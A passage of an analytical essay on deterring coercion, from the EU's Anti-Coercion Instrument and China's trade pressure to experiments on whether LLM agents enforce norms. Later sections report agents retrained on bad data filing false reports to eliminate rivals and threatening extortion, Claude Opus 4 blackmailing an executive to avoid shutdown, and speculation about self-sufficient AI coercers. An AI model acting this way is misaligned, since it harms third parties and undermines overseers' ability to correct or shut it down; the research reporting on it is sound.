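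Some states go beyond neutrality and join the stronger side. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt found that states usually unite against a threatening power, but that weak states near it are more likely to give in and join it. Randall Schweller objected in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that many states join for a share of the gains. After the Munich Agreement, Poland took a border district from Czechoslovakia, and Germany and Italy awarded part of Slovakia to Hungary. Neither country benefited in the long run, because Germany invaded Poland less than a year later and occupied Hungary in 1944. But a government that expects the coercer to win anyway may still prefer a share to nothing.

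### Promising to retaliate together

China has often used its market to punish governments that deal with Taiwan or criticise its conduct. Political scientist Victor Cha and his co-authors collected more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure on states, companies and individuals for a 2026 book, according to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*. Almost none of the targets could hurt China much on their own.

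Cha (2023), in *Collective Resilience*, proposed that the targets promise to retaliate together if China coerces any one of them. They would restrict "high-dependence trade", meaning goods that China gets mainly from them. This applies collective defence to trade, and it relies on the fact that even a country with a huge market badly needs some imports. In 2020, for example, China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. But it kept buying Australian iron ore, which made up most of its iron ore imports and was hard to replace.

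Retaliating is difficult for coalition members because each has to hurt its own exporters for the sake of another country. If Japan stops selling China a chemical because China has banned Norwegian salmon, Japanese firms lose the sales and may lose the customer for good. China can also exempt Japan from later pressure in return for staying out. A promise made in advance to retaliate would help if breaking it carried a penalty, but governments have so far been reluctant to accept one.

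Drezner doubted that the problem justified such an aggressive response, since most countries China has targeted made no major change in their alliances and offered at most rhetorical or symbolic commitments. This is a fair objection to exaggerated accounts of Chinese power, but symbolic commitments are often what China demands, as when it tells a government what to call a Taiwanese office. The record of open disputes also omits governments that gave up a policy because they expected punishment.

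Katada (2026) accepts that lopsided dependence invites abuse but recommends that countries diversify their trade and widen their networks rather than retaliate. Diversification reduces the harm a coercer can threaten, so a target is less likely to concede, and it does not require anyone to carry out a costly threat. But its effect on a coalition is mixed. If Australia found other buyers for its iron ore and China found other sellers, China could do less harm to Australia, but Australia would also have less to withhold when China threatened another country.

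### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has turned joint retaliation into law. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 27 December 2023, covers cases in which a foreign government applies or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The procedure has four stages:

1. The European Commission examines the case, normally for up to four months.
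2. The Council, where the member governments vote, decides whether the conduct is coercion.
3. The EU tries to settle the matter by negotiation.
4. If that fails, it can restrict the other country's access to its markets, including services, investment and public contracts.

The Council needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026) compiled 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. In the broadest episode, only seven members were directly affected or particularly exposed. Twelve members do not appear in the data.

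A coercer that picks its targets carefully can therefore count on most governments having little at stake. It needs 13 governments to withhold support, or four if their countries have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, as Germany, Italy, Spain and any fourth member do. An abstention counts as a vote against, so these governments do not have to defend the coercer.

As of October 2026, the EU had never used the instrument, according to the Chinese news site China.com. Because a successful threat is never carried out, the two best-known disputes are better evidence of the instrument's value than its lack of use.

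Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in November 2021 under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". Lithuanian goods soon stopped clearing Chinese customs. Only about 1 per cent of Lithuania's exports went to China, so China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. The EU could not use its anti-coercion instrument, which did not yet exist. The Commission had promised such a law earlier in 2021 and published its proposal that December, and the dispute gave governments a concrete reason to pass it. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization instead, suspended the case in January 2024 and let it lapse a year later. The pressure on multinationals would have been hard to prove in any procedure, because a company that wants to keep its Chinese customers is unlikely to testify.

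The instrument was available by the time the second dispute arose. In January 2026 Denmark and seven European allies sent a small group of soldiers to Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory that President Trump wanted to acquire. Trump responded by threatening new tariffs on all eight, as Cook (2026) recounts in *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland*. The tariffs were to start at 10 per cent on 1 February and rise to 25 per cent in June unless there was a deal to sell the island. The instrument was written for cases like this, where a threat of economic harm backs a demand for territory, and the UN Charter's ban on threats of force does not cover them.

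President Macron of France called for the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument. Other governments preferred to talk first, but kept ready a separate package of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. Four days after making the threat, Trump withdrew it, citing a framework agreed with NATO's secretary general. European preparations may have helped, but American share prices had also fallen sharply, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more. The instrument had not deterred Trump from making the threat. European governments depended on American weapons and on American help for Ukraine, so they had reason to fear the consequences of a trade war.

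The EU has since turned to supporting the target. In September it offered Greenland €200 million over two years for projects such as hydropower and education. This aid makes it easier for Greenland to refuse but does not penalise the threat.

GTPO proposes that the Commission, not the Council, should decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over retaliation. That would separate a question of fact from the decision to risk a trade war. A coercer could no longer block the finding by winning over a few governments, though it could still win them over before the vote on retaliation. The Commission also plans a solidarity mechanism to support members under pressure, which it is due to present in December 2026. Such funding can make it more expensive to buy a member off. In the earlier example, a fund that paid each partner 1.5 for staying loyal would have the same effect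 as a penalty of 1.5 for selling.

France and Germany want a new rapid-response tool, but Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the EU already has the tools it needs against coercion and lacks only agreement to use them. Schaupp also wrote the GTPO paper, so the two sources are not independent, but the voting figures support their assessment. Member states would be just as reluctant to use a new instrument that required the same majority.

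### A coercer that needs nothing from the others

Suppose the coercer with five partners spends years building up stocks, finding substitutes and learning to make what it used to import. Once its dealings with each partner are worth less than 2.4 to it, even all five together cannot deter a demand worth 12. If those dealings are worth nothing, it makes no difference how many partners join or how loyal they are. Legal title and recognition are also worthless to a coercer that never needs anyone to honour them, so voiding its gains does not hurt it either.

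The target can still refuse. A party that makes a demand must want something it cannot take by force, or would rather not, such as a signature, a password or someone's labour. But when the coercer has no outside penalties to fear, only what it would lose by carrying out the threat can deter it. If it would lose nothing, any chance of concession makes the threat worth trying.

No state is in this position. Even North Korea, one of the most isolated, depends on China for nearly all its trade. A superhuman AI that could produce everything it used would come much closer.

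A coalition has the most influence over a party that could outgrow it before that party becomes independent, while it still wants something only the coalition can give. In 1990, West and East Germany needed the consent of the four powers that had defeated Germany in 1945 before a united country could have full sovereignty. In return, the two German states promised that the united country would limit its forces to 370,000 troops, have no nuclear weapons and accept the existing border with Poland. Germany still has many reasons to keep those promises, including its trade and alliances. A party that expected to need nobody could sign the same terms and break them later, so the coalition would have to insist on limits that the party could not physically undo.

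## Whether AI agents follow and enforce norms

Guilds, governments and insurers can punish one another because each wants something the others can withhold. The usual punishments may not work on an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, because it has no savings to lose and cannot go to prison. Researchers have tested whether agents built on language models follow norms and punish those who break them. The results range from near-perfect enforcement to none, sometimes for the same model.

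### What an AI agent can lose

The law controls human agents, such as employees and brokers, partly through the threat of dismissal, fines and disgrace. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that these threats will work well on AI agents. Dismissing an AI agent may be expensive if a bank or hospital depends on it, and a capable agent might resist being shut down. Fines, prison and disgrace deter only those who value money, freedom and standing, whereas an AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions direct it to.

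A penalty therefore counts as S in the coercer's calculation only if it sets back the agent's own goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to sell as many phones as possible on an online marketplace. A fine on the company doesn't affect the agent's calculation unless the agent has some reason to count the company's costs. Losing its marketplace account does, because it can't sell phones there without one. Closing the account also stops an agent that ignores this risk from doing more harm there.

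Developers could give agents interests of their own so that ordinary penalties would deter them, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Penalties could instead target the company behind the agent, which does care about money and reputation and can retrain or replace the agent. That takes time, so it works better against a habit of making threats than against a threat that expires in an hour.

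A community can bring a norm to bear on AI agents by three routes.

| Route | Why a penalty would matter to the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train the norm into the model | Developers penalise violations during training, so the model learns to avoid them | Later training can undo it |
| Write the norm into the agent's instructions | The instructions tell it to count the penalty as a loss | The person writing them may want the norm broken |
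| Build an institution that detects and penalises violations | The penalty removes something the agent needs for its task | Agents can turn the institution against one another |

### What training adds and removes

Training can make a model more cooperative. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), models from the Qwen 2.5 family played the common-project game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. Models trained to follow instructions started with larger contributions than "base" models, which only predict text. Instruction training affected the opening contribution more than any other setting did.

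Training models to reason at length before they answer seems to have the opposite effect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed to a common project in 96 of 100 trials, while the company's reasoning model o1 did so in 20. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its rate fell to 33 per cent. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, which is the usual advantage of a holdout.

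Reasoning does not always have this effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and in 93 with it. A model's conclusions after thinking probably depend on what else its developers trained it to value.

A small amount of bad training can also damage an unrelated norm. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) retrained a model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, placed copies of it in simulated markets, and told them to follow the market rules. These agents broke the rules far more often than copies retrained on good advice and secure code, although neither set of examples mentioned markets. A community that relies on trained norms therefore has to worry about every later change to the model, including changes made by people who never thought about the norm.

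### Norms written into instructions

Instructions are easier to change than training, and some models follow them faithfully. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, used them to test a metanorm. Eight agents running on the model Llama 3 70B sat at two tables and agreed to split the bill, so each gained by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. The instructions gave each agent one of four strategies:

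- Moralists ordered cheaply and punished both those who did not and those who failed to punish.
- Cooperator-punishers ordered cheaply and punished only the expensive orders.
- Easy-going cooperators ordered cheaply and punished nobody.
- Reluctant cooperators ordered expensively until someone punished them.

The agents always followed their strategies. After each meal, an agent compared its score with another's and adopted the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the other's lead in points. A lead of 3 makes a switch about 95 per cent likely.

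Reluctant cooperators disappeared when punishers gave up 1 to take 3 or 6 from the offender. When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues let the model set these amounts, reluctant cooperators took over, in one case by the second meal. The model apparently chose penalties too small to deter anyone. The experiment had only six simulations of ten meals each, and a formula determined which strategies spread. It is good evidence that a model can carry out a metanorm someone has written for it, but it gives little reason to think agents would adopt one themselves.

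Agents may respond more to a stated rule than to the money behind it. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 104 agents invented personalities and asked how willing they were to do things like donate or recycle. Across five models, telling agents that an institution required the action raised their willingness more consistently than offering rewards or penalties. Money reliably affected only two of the models, and less than it affects people. This fits Kolt's doubts about fines, although the agents only stated their intentions and gave nothing up.

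Zhou and colleagues found that unequal treatment reduced AI agents' willingness to help by 19 to 32 per cent. They also placed GPT-4o agents in a network where each could see what its neighbours did, and imposed unequal burdens on a fifth of the agents. By the tenth round most of the agents reported unfairness, including many that had not been treated unfairly. If agents respond to penalties in the same way, a community that punishes weak coercers and spares strong ones could lose the support of agents it never punished.

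### Observers that punish selfishness

Third-party punishment is the closest match in these experiments to the penalties that outsiders might impose on a coercer. Li and Shirado gave each model 100 chances to pay to punish a selfish player, first as the victim and then as an uninvolved observer.

| Model | Punished as the victim | Punished as an observer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
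| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

The observers' punishment rates are mostly far above the roughly 60 per cent in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment in Zurich. People punish more severely when they are the victims, whereas these models punished more severely as observers or showed no difference. This may be because developers train models to be accommodating towards whoever they are dealing with, which would restrain them from avenging themselves but not from defending somebody else. Li and Shirado did not test this explanation. Reasoning made OpenAI's and Google's models less willing to punish as observers, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's more willing, so more reasoning does not consistently reduce enforcement.

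Models also differ in how they weigh the cost of punishing. Zhou and colleagues had agents watch one player divide $30 with another. The agent could accept the division and keep $10, or give up some of its money to wipe out the divider's share. The 54 people who did the same task punished less as divisions became fairer and as punishing became more expensive. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 behaved much like the people, but DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions at almost any price, and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B rarely punished at all. An enforcer that ignores the price is useful for deterrence, because the coercer cannot escape a penalty by making it expensive to impose, but it could also ruin its owner financially over a trivial offence.

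*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated an experiment in which Jordan and colleagues had found that people trust those who punish selfishness. Every GPT-4o agent punished until the researchers gave the agents different personalities. Other agents trusted punishers more and sent them 22 per cent more money, but only when a prompt told them to think about what kind of partner they faced. Agents punished much less often when nobody would learn of it, though many still did. People likewise punish partly for reputation and partly on principle, but a model trained on human writing could produce the same pattern without having a reputation to protect.

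### Groups with a power to punish

An institution has to keep a group cooperating over many rounds, which is harder than making one decision about one selfish act, as an observer does in these games.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model each chose, before each of 15 rounds, between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group whose members could not. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among the members. Spending one token on a reward gave the recipient one token, and spending one on punishment took three from the punished agent.

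| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of choices for the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

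Llama agents matched the people's contributions, but people punished more than they rewarded, and all nine models and settings tested did the opposite. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which they need to do only when somebody free-rides. To achieve the same with rewards, each contributor would have to receive at least 15.4 tokens every round. Rewards also work poorly against threats because they invite more threats.

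Joining an institution did not guarantee that it would work. The o3-mini agents on the medium setting always chose the group with sanctions, but their contributions stayed at about 10. In the only run on the high setting, agents earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided sanctions, and one explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

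Teo found that the power to punish made no model more cooperative. In the human version of the game, it raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In the Qwen models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Three of the middle-sized models punished those who gave more, as some people in Athens and Muscat did, and the largest model punished those who gave less. Those people may have been taking revenge, but the agents' punishments were almost unrelated to punishment they had just received.

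Teo's explanation is that these models pick a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and keep to it from round to round. Deterrence cannot work on an agent that does not change its conduct when others punish it. The software that read the models' answers counted unclear ones as zero punishment, which understates how much they punished. However, the largest model did adjust its contribution when Teo told it what others would contribute, adding between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, about as much as people do.

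Agents can also write the norm themselves. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents harvest a shared resource that grows back unless they take too much. In each round, they can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they see how well others have done. Each agent then proposes a rule in plain language, and the group votes. Everyone receives the winning rule verbatim for the next round. Models differed systematically in how well they formed norms and sustained the resource. Voting on one text gives agents a common definition of the offence, as the written list of royal abuses did for the Whigs and Tories. Each agent still judges for itself whether someone has broken the rule, so two agents can interpret it differently.

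### False reports as a weapon

All these institutions depend on agents using the power to punish for its intended purpose. Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens when half the agents misuse it. Their agents competed in three settings for 15 rounds: advertising products on social media, answering chatbot users' requests, and fishing in a shared lake. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards. Any agent could report another for breaking them, and at first every report removed the reported agent from the game.

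The half of the agents that Ye and Steinhardt had retrained on bad advice and insecure code used the reports to eliminate competitors. In advertising and chatbots, they filed a much larger share of false reports than the well-behaved agents did, and the well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the violators. Their training examples had not included this tactic, and some of them described the plan in their written reasoning. More retraining led to more false reports. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, behaved in much the same way.

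In the fishing game, the same agents mostly reported real violations. An agent on social media gains customers by removing an honest competitor, whereas overfishing harms everyone at the lake, including the agent that reports it. But agents that Ye and Steinhardt had merely instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports at the lake that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Agents can also use the power to report for extortion. For example, an agent could threaten to file a false report unless a competitor hands over its best customers. Under the first rule, an agent loses nothing by filing a report, so C is 0, and if there is no outside penalty, the threat is worth making however unlikely the competitor is to give in. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few retrained agents threaten competitors or try to recruit others to file reports, though such messages were rare.

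### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for handling reports. The scores below measure how well each rule removed violators while sparing agents that hadn't broken any norms. A rule that removed agents at random would score 1.

| What happens after a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst score in 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
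| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| As above, but a false report removes its author | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| The author's record decides how much the report counts | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The first three columns of scores are for retrained agents. The last column covers these and nine tests with agents instructed to be aggressive or to abuse the reports.

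Checking reports helped, but a liar whose report failed the check could file another. Removing agents that filed false reports stopped this, and was the best rule against agents explicitly told to lie. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or whose true reports the checker had rejected. In the chatbot game, the rule did worse than chance.

The last two rules give each agent a reputation between 0 and 1. If v of its reports have proved true and f false, its reputation is

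(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. The checker looks at an accused agent only when the combined reputations of those reporting it reach 2/3, so a report from one new agent is enough, but a proven liar's report leads to a check only if others report the same agent. An agent can get around this rule by mixing true reports with false ones, since two true reports make up for each false one.

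The final rule closes that loophole by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), so each false report takes more true reports to offset than the last. If k is 3, an agent needs six true reports to restore its reputation after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. A liar loses its influence but stays in the game until others report it for real violations, so an honest mistake never leads to removal. This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 tests. It also needed less checking than the second rule in eight of them, because the checker could ignore known liars.

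The design resembles the law merchant's records, with an added safeguard against malicious complaints. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to fool the checker, which was a very small model. Their scores measure which agents the rules removed, so they are evidence that an institution can shut violators out. They do not measure whether the risk of removal deterred any agent from breaking the rules.

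### Why the results conflict

GPT-4o punished selfish players in 98 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials and in all of the trials that Cross and colleagues ran without personalities, but almost never in the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran. In the first two experiments, it faced a plainly selfish stranger and could either punish or do nothing. In the third, it could also reward others, and it played with copies of itself that never gave less than a quarter of their tokens, so there was little to punish.

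The choice of model explains other differences. Teo's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the model that rarely punished in Zhou and colleagues' test had seven billion. Results from such models are weak evidence about larger ones, and all the models in these experiments are much less capable than the strongest of late 2026. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Felipe Affonso of 25 models in 38 games, in which cooperation varied 48-fold between models and collapsed in the last round of games with a known end. Teo's smaller models kept cooperating to the end. If stronger models do look ahead in this way, penalties that depend on future dealings will restrain them only while they expect more dealings.

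A population of 104 agents with a realistic mixture of personalities will punish at a realistic rate partly because the researcher wrote that mixture into the prompts. In commercial use, the operator writes the prompt and may prefer an agent that leaves enforcement to others.

Small changes in wording can also affect contributions. When the prompt described the game as a competition, Teo's smaller models contributed more and the larger ones contributed less. Calling the penalty a "fee" or "points" changed contributions too, by several tokens in some models but in no consistent direction. Some results also rest on very few runs, and o3-mini on its high setting was run only once.

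The results of Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment appear in many articles and textbooks that were probably in the models' training data, so a model that punishes a player for a selfish split may be repeating the behaviour described there. Li and Shirado did not tell their agents that a game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from the literature that cooperation is rewarded in repeated games. Gupta and colleagues hid the link between actions and payoffs for a similar reason. Recalling a human norm could still be useful, since people also learn norms without deriving them. But an agent that relies on recall may miss an offence unlike any in its training data.

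### From free-riding to threats

These experiments concern stinginess, overuse of a shared resource, and misleading or harmful content. None of them lets an agent commit itself to harming another and then lets outsiders punish it for doing so. Agents have made threats in other experiments. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email, where they could learn that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it rarer but did not stop it. The scenario had no bystander who could have penalised the threat, so it shows that instructions were not enough but not whether institutions would have helped.

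Recognising an illegitimate threat is also harder than recognising a false advertisement. Even for simpler norms, Ye and Steinhardt's automatic judge agreed with a more expensive one on only 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Most of the errors seem to have been missed violations, not false accusations. To judge a threat, an agent would also need to know what the target had a right to, which is hard to determine for boycotts, strikes and cuts in aid. Misaligned agents would soon learn to report every hard bargain as a threat.

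The form of the penalty also matters. Removing an agent works against free-riding because free-riding continues over many rounds, and removal prevents the next violation. A coercer may need only one round, and removing it does not stop a threat it has handed to a separate program, like Alice's timer. Removal and reputation also depend on stable identities. Kolt notes that an agent can create other agents to help with its tasks, and a coercer could use them to make its threats. In Ye and Steinhardt's design, every newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, so an operator who can open accounts at will can escape a reputation for lying by opening a new one. To prevent this, the platform would have to charge for accounts or tie them to a responsible person or company.

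AI agents may also give in to coercion too easily. Li and Shirado had models decide which offers to refuse in the ultimatum game. On average, GPT-4o would accept as little as 10 per cent of the money and o1 about 7 per cent, whereas people often refuse offers below 20 per cent. Only DeepSeek-R1 had a minimum close to that, at 22 per cent. An agent that settles for so little would be an attractive target for coercion, because q would be high. An operator might reduce the danger by giving the agent no authority to make large concessions. This would have the same effect as Italy's freeze on the assets of kidnap victims' families, provided that coercers know about it.

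Ye and Steinhardt's simulation would need few changes to test a norm against threats, since its agents can already send private messages and report one another. Researchers could let an agent commit itself to filing a false report, or to flooding the lake with boats, unless a competitor gave way. They could measure how often outsiders reported the threat, how often outsiders mistook a refusal to trade for a threat, and whether agents threatened less when reports led to removal. They could also compare agents that knew about the penalty with agents that did not, to separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of removing agents, which the existing scores cannot do.

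## AI agents that commit first or stay outside the norm

Experiments on today's models can show how agents behave under an existing norm. People have argued by analogy, not experiment, about whether much more capable agents would build such a norm themselves and what would happen if some committed before it existed. Most of this argument took place in online discussions of Kokotajlo's commitment race.

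### Why advanced agents might suppress threats

Threats can be rare even when most people would give in to them. In a later comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo noted that most people would pay to free a kidnapped loved one, yet kidnappers do not seize a tenth of the population every year, because governments suppress the crime. Governments also practise what Kokotajlo called "their own much more benign version", jailing people who don't pay taxes or obey the law.

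Kokotajlo thought that if AIs took over the world and handled threats only as well as people do, they would most likely "talk it over, squabble a bit, maybe get into a fight here and there", then create norms and a stable government. By default, Kokotajlo expected them to be much better at this than people.

A bully's prospects also depend on whom it expects to meet. Committing to harsh demands works against consequentialists, which Kokotajlo defines narrowly as agents that consider only the options still open to them. Against agents that resist exploitation on principle, it leads to fights, and other agents may join forces against the bully before it acts. Kokotajlo thought most AIs would start out with some such principles, because people rarely build pure consequentialists and the history behind an AI probably includes many defences against exploitation. An agent that understands the commitment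 race also has reason to stop being a consequentialist.

Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that the way people handle threats was reassuring. He argued that many people give in to empty threats, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and film heroes regularly give in. AIs that learned from people or deferred to them might inherit this weakness. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs deferring to people would be only about as competent as those people, and thought this accounted for much of the risk of a really nasty conflict.

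Wei Dai also argued that the strong could exploit the weak far more thoroughly than they do now. A human tyrant has to keep subjects alive to work and keep them from getting unhappy enough to rebel. A superintelligent coercer could tell its victims to build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over. Threats could then be disastrous even if they were as rare as kidnapping is today.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that agents may be good at collective action, such as paying for a common defence, without being good at avoiding commitment races. The traps in these races are subtle, and a generally intelligent agent that has never thought about them may handle them badly.

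### The conditions behind the comparison

Kidnapping is rare where there is a working police force because several conditions hold at once:

1. The coercer needs something from the community.
2. Others can see the threat and tell who made it.
3. Enforcers agree on what counts as coercion.
4. Enforcers carry out the punishment.
5. The norm exists before would-be coercers bind themselves.

Suppose that 20 agents deal with a coercer, that each can withhold dealings worth 1 to the coercer, and that the coercer would gain 10 from a successful threat against somebody else. If all the conditions hold, the penalty S is 20. A penalty of 10 is enough to deter even a coercer that is certain of success, so up to ten of the agents can stay outside the norm without removing the deterrent.

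### Coercers that are hard to hurt

In 2019 Kokotajlo warned that some AI bullies might be harder to retaliate against than people. A human kidnapper, for example, needs food, sleep and somewhere to spend the ransom. AIs might also care less about reputation. A person who gives in to one bully expects others to notice, but an AI may not believe other powerful agents are watching. Or the threat may be so destructive that yielding seems better than keeping a reputation for firmness.

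In the example, halving what each enforcer can withhold weakens the norm as much as losing half the enforcers. If each can withhold only 0.6, S is 12 and the norm still works with up to three enforcers missing. At 0.5 it needs all of them, and below 0.5 even unanimous enforcement fails against a coercer that is sure of success.

This condition will probably hold at first, because early AI agents run on computers that other parties own and power. It could fail later for a few agents that become self-sufficient. A community might cope with weak self-sufficient agents by helping their targets resist, but it cannot cope with one that is stronger than everybody else.

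### Threats that only the target sees

A threat has to reach its target, but nobody else needs to know about it. Family and colleagues notice when a person is kidnapped, but a threat from one program to another may leave no trace that outsiders can see, and the coercer can also demand silence.

If the other conditions hold and all 20 agents are ready to act, the norm still works when up to half of all victims stay silent. If 40 per cent stay silent, the average penalty is 12, and the norm still works if at most three enforcers stay out.

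AIs might be easier to inspect than people, since they could show one another their source code. But DiGiovanni pointed out that an AI reading another's code must also verify that the code controls the other agent, which may have the motive and ability to deceive. A bully would want its target to be able to verify its commitment while everyone else remained in doubt. In another comment, DiGiovanni wrote that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk were unsure whether a little more transparency would help cooperation on balance. It makes better agreements possible, but it could also make threats more believable.

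### Enforcers with different definitions

An agent that sincerely thinks the coercer is in the right weakens the norm more than one that stays out. Suppose each dissenter keeps dealing with the coercer and also makes up for the dealings that one enforcer withholds. With k dissenters, S is 20 − 2k, so the norm holds with up to five of them, compared with up to ten agents that do nothing. The limit is lower if dissenters also punish the enforcers, as Kokotajlo's two machines do when they disagree about fair shares.

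Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a nearly absolute rule against being exploited, with a classifier that checks each option the agent considers. A clever coercer would look for an exploitative demand that the classifier misses. The danger is greatest if the coercer can run a copy of the agent and test demands on it until one works. Kokotajlo answered that the classifier should treat any demand found this way as exploitation, but this helps only if the agent knows about the copy.

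If all agents used the same classifier, they would agree on what counts as coercion, but they would also share the classifier's blind spots. A coercer that found a gap in the classifier would face no enforcers instead of 20. If each agent had its own classifier, a single gap would matter less, but the agents would disagree more often about ordinary cases.

### Enforcers that back down, or cannot

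AIs' ability to rewrite their own code makes their threats more believable, and it would also make their commitments to punish more believable. People cannot bind themselves so easily. Kokotajlo's example is Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who devotes his life to revenge, but only after his father is murdered. An enforcer that had bound itself to punish coercers could not leave the punishing to others, so the community would have less need of a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish.

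The drawback is that such an enforcer cannot relent after a mistake. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out threats, and so forces the other to work as a slave. The slave then becomes someone who always ignores threats. The owner can plainly see this, so threats become pointless and the slavery ends. One day the owner forgets and threatens to blow up the island unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to become a person who ignores threats even though ignoring that particular threat is irrational.

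Enforcers that remain consequentialists have the opposite weakness. If a coercer commits to attacking anyone who joins a boycott, they will back down when they expect the attack to hurt them more than staying out would. The norm in the example still works if ten of the 20 agents back down, but an eleventh leaves S at 9, and the most confident coercers will then go ahead. It is hard to predict from current models how many would back down, because the same model may punish nearly always in one game and hardly ever in another.

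### Commitments older than the norm

A penalty deters only agents that know about it when they decide whether to commit. If an agent binds itself early in its development, before it has learned of the norm or thought much about other agents, no later penalty can deter it. The community can still contain or fight it.

Suppose each agent has an independent 2 per cent chance of binding itself to coerce others before it learns of the norm. Among 20 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and among 100 it is about 87 per cent. If the aim is to prevent every such threat, there can therefore be no holdouts. If the aim is only to keep such threats rare, a few holdouts may be tolerable, as long as they are not strong and do not clash with one another.

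Early commitments are central to a dispute between Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni over the strict rule against being exploited. DiGiovanni objected that exploiters can use the same reasoning as those who adopt the rule. An agent that fears losing bargaining power if it compromises may adopt its own rule never to accept a fair division, and may refuse to reconsider for the same reason. The rule against exploitation then seems to depend on the other party being a consequentialist, as bullying does.

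Kokotajlo replied that exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, though a hostile agent may still harm it. DiGiovanni called the first point trivially true. The hard part is avoiding the harm, which even a smart agent can cause by carrying out a commitment that looked profitable in advance. DiGiovanni thought that few agents would make such commitments, because they require extreme values and little to lose, but was less sure about misaligned AIs. Kokotajlo suspected that several factors favour fair agents but did not think they were strong enough to eliminate the problem.

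Training may not select for fairness in these cases. DiGiovanni argued that agents succeed because others treat them well after observing them. An agent can therefore learn to make visible, cooperative commitments without learning to be fair to someone who chose their demand without seeing those commitments.

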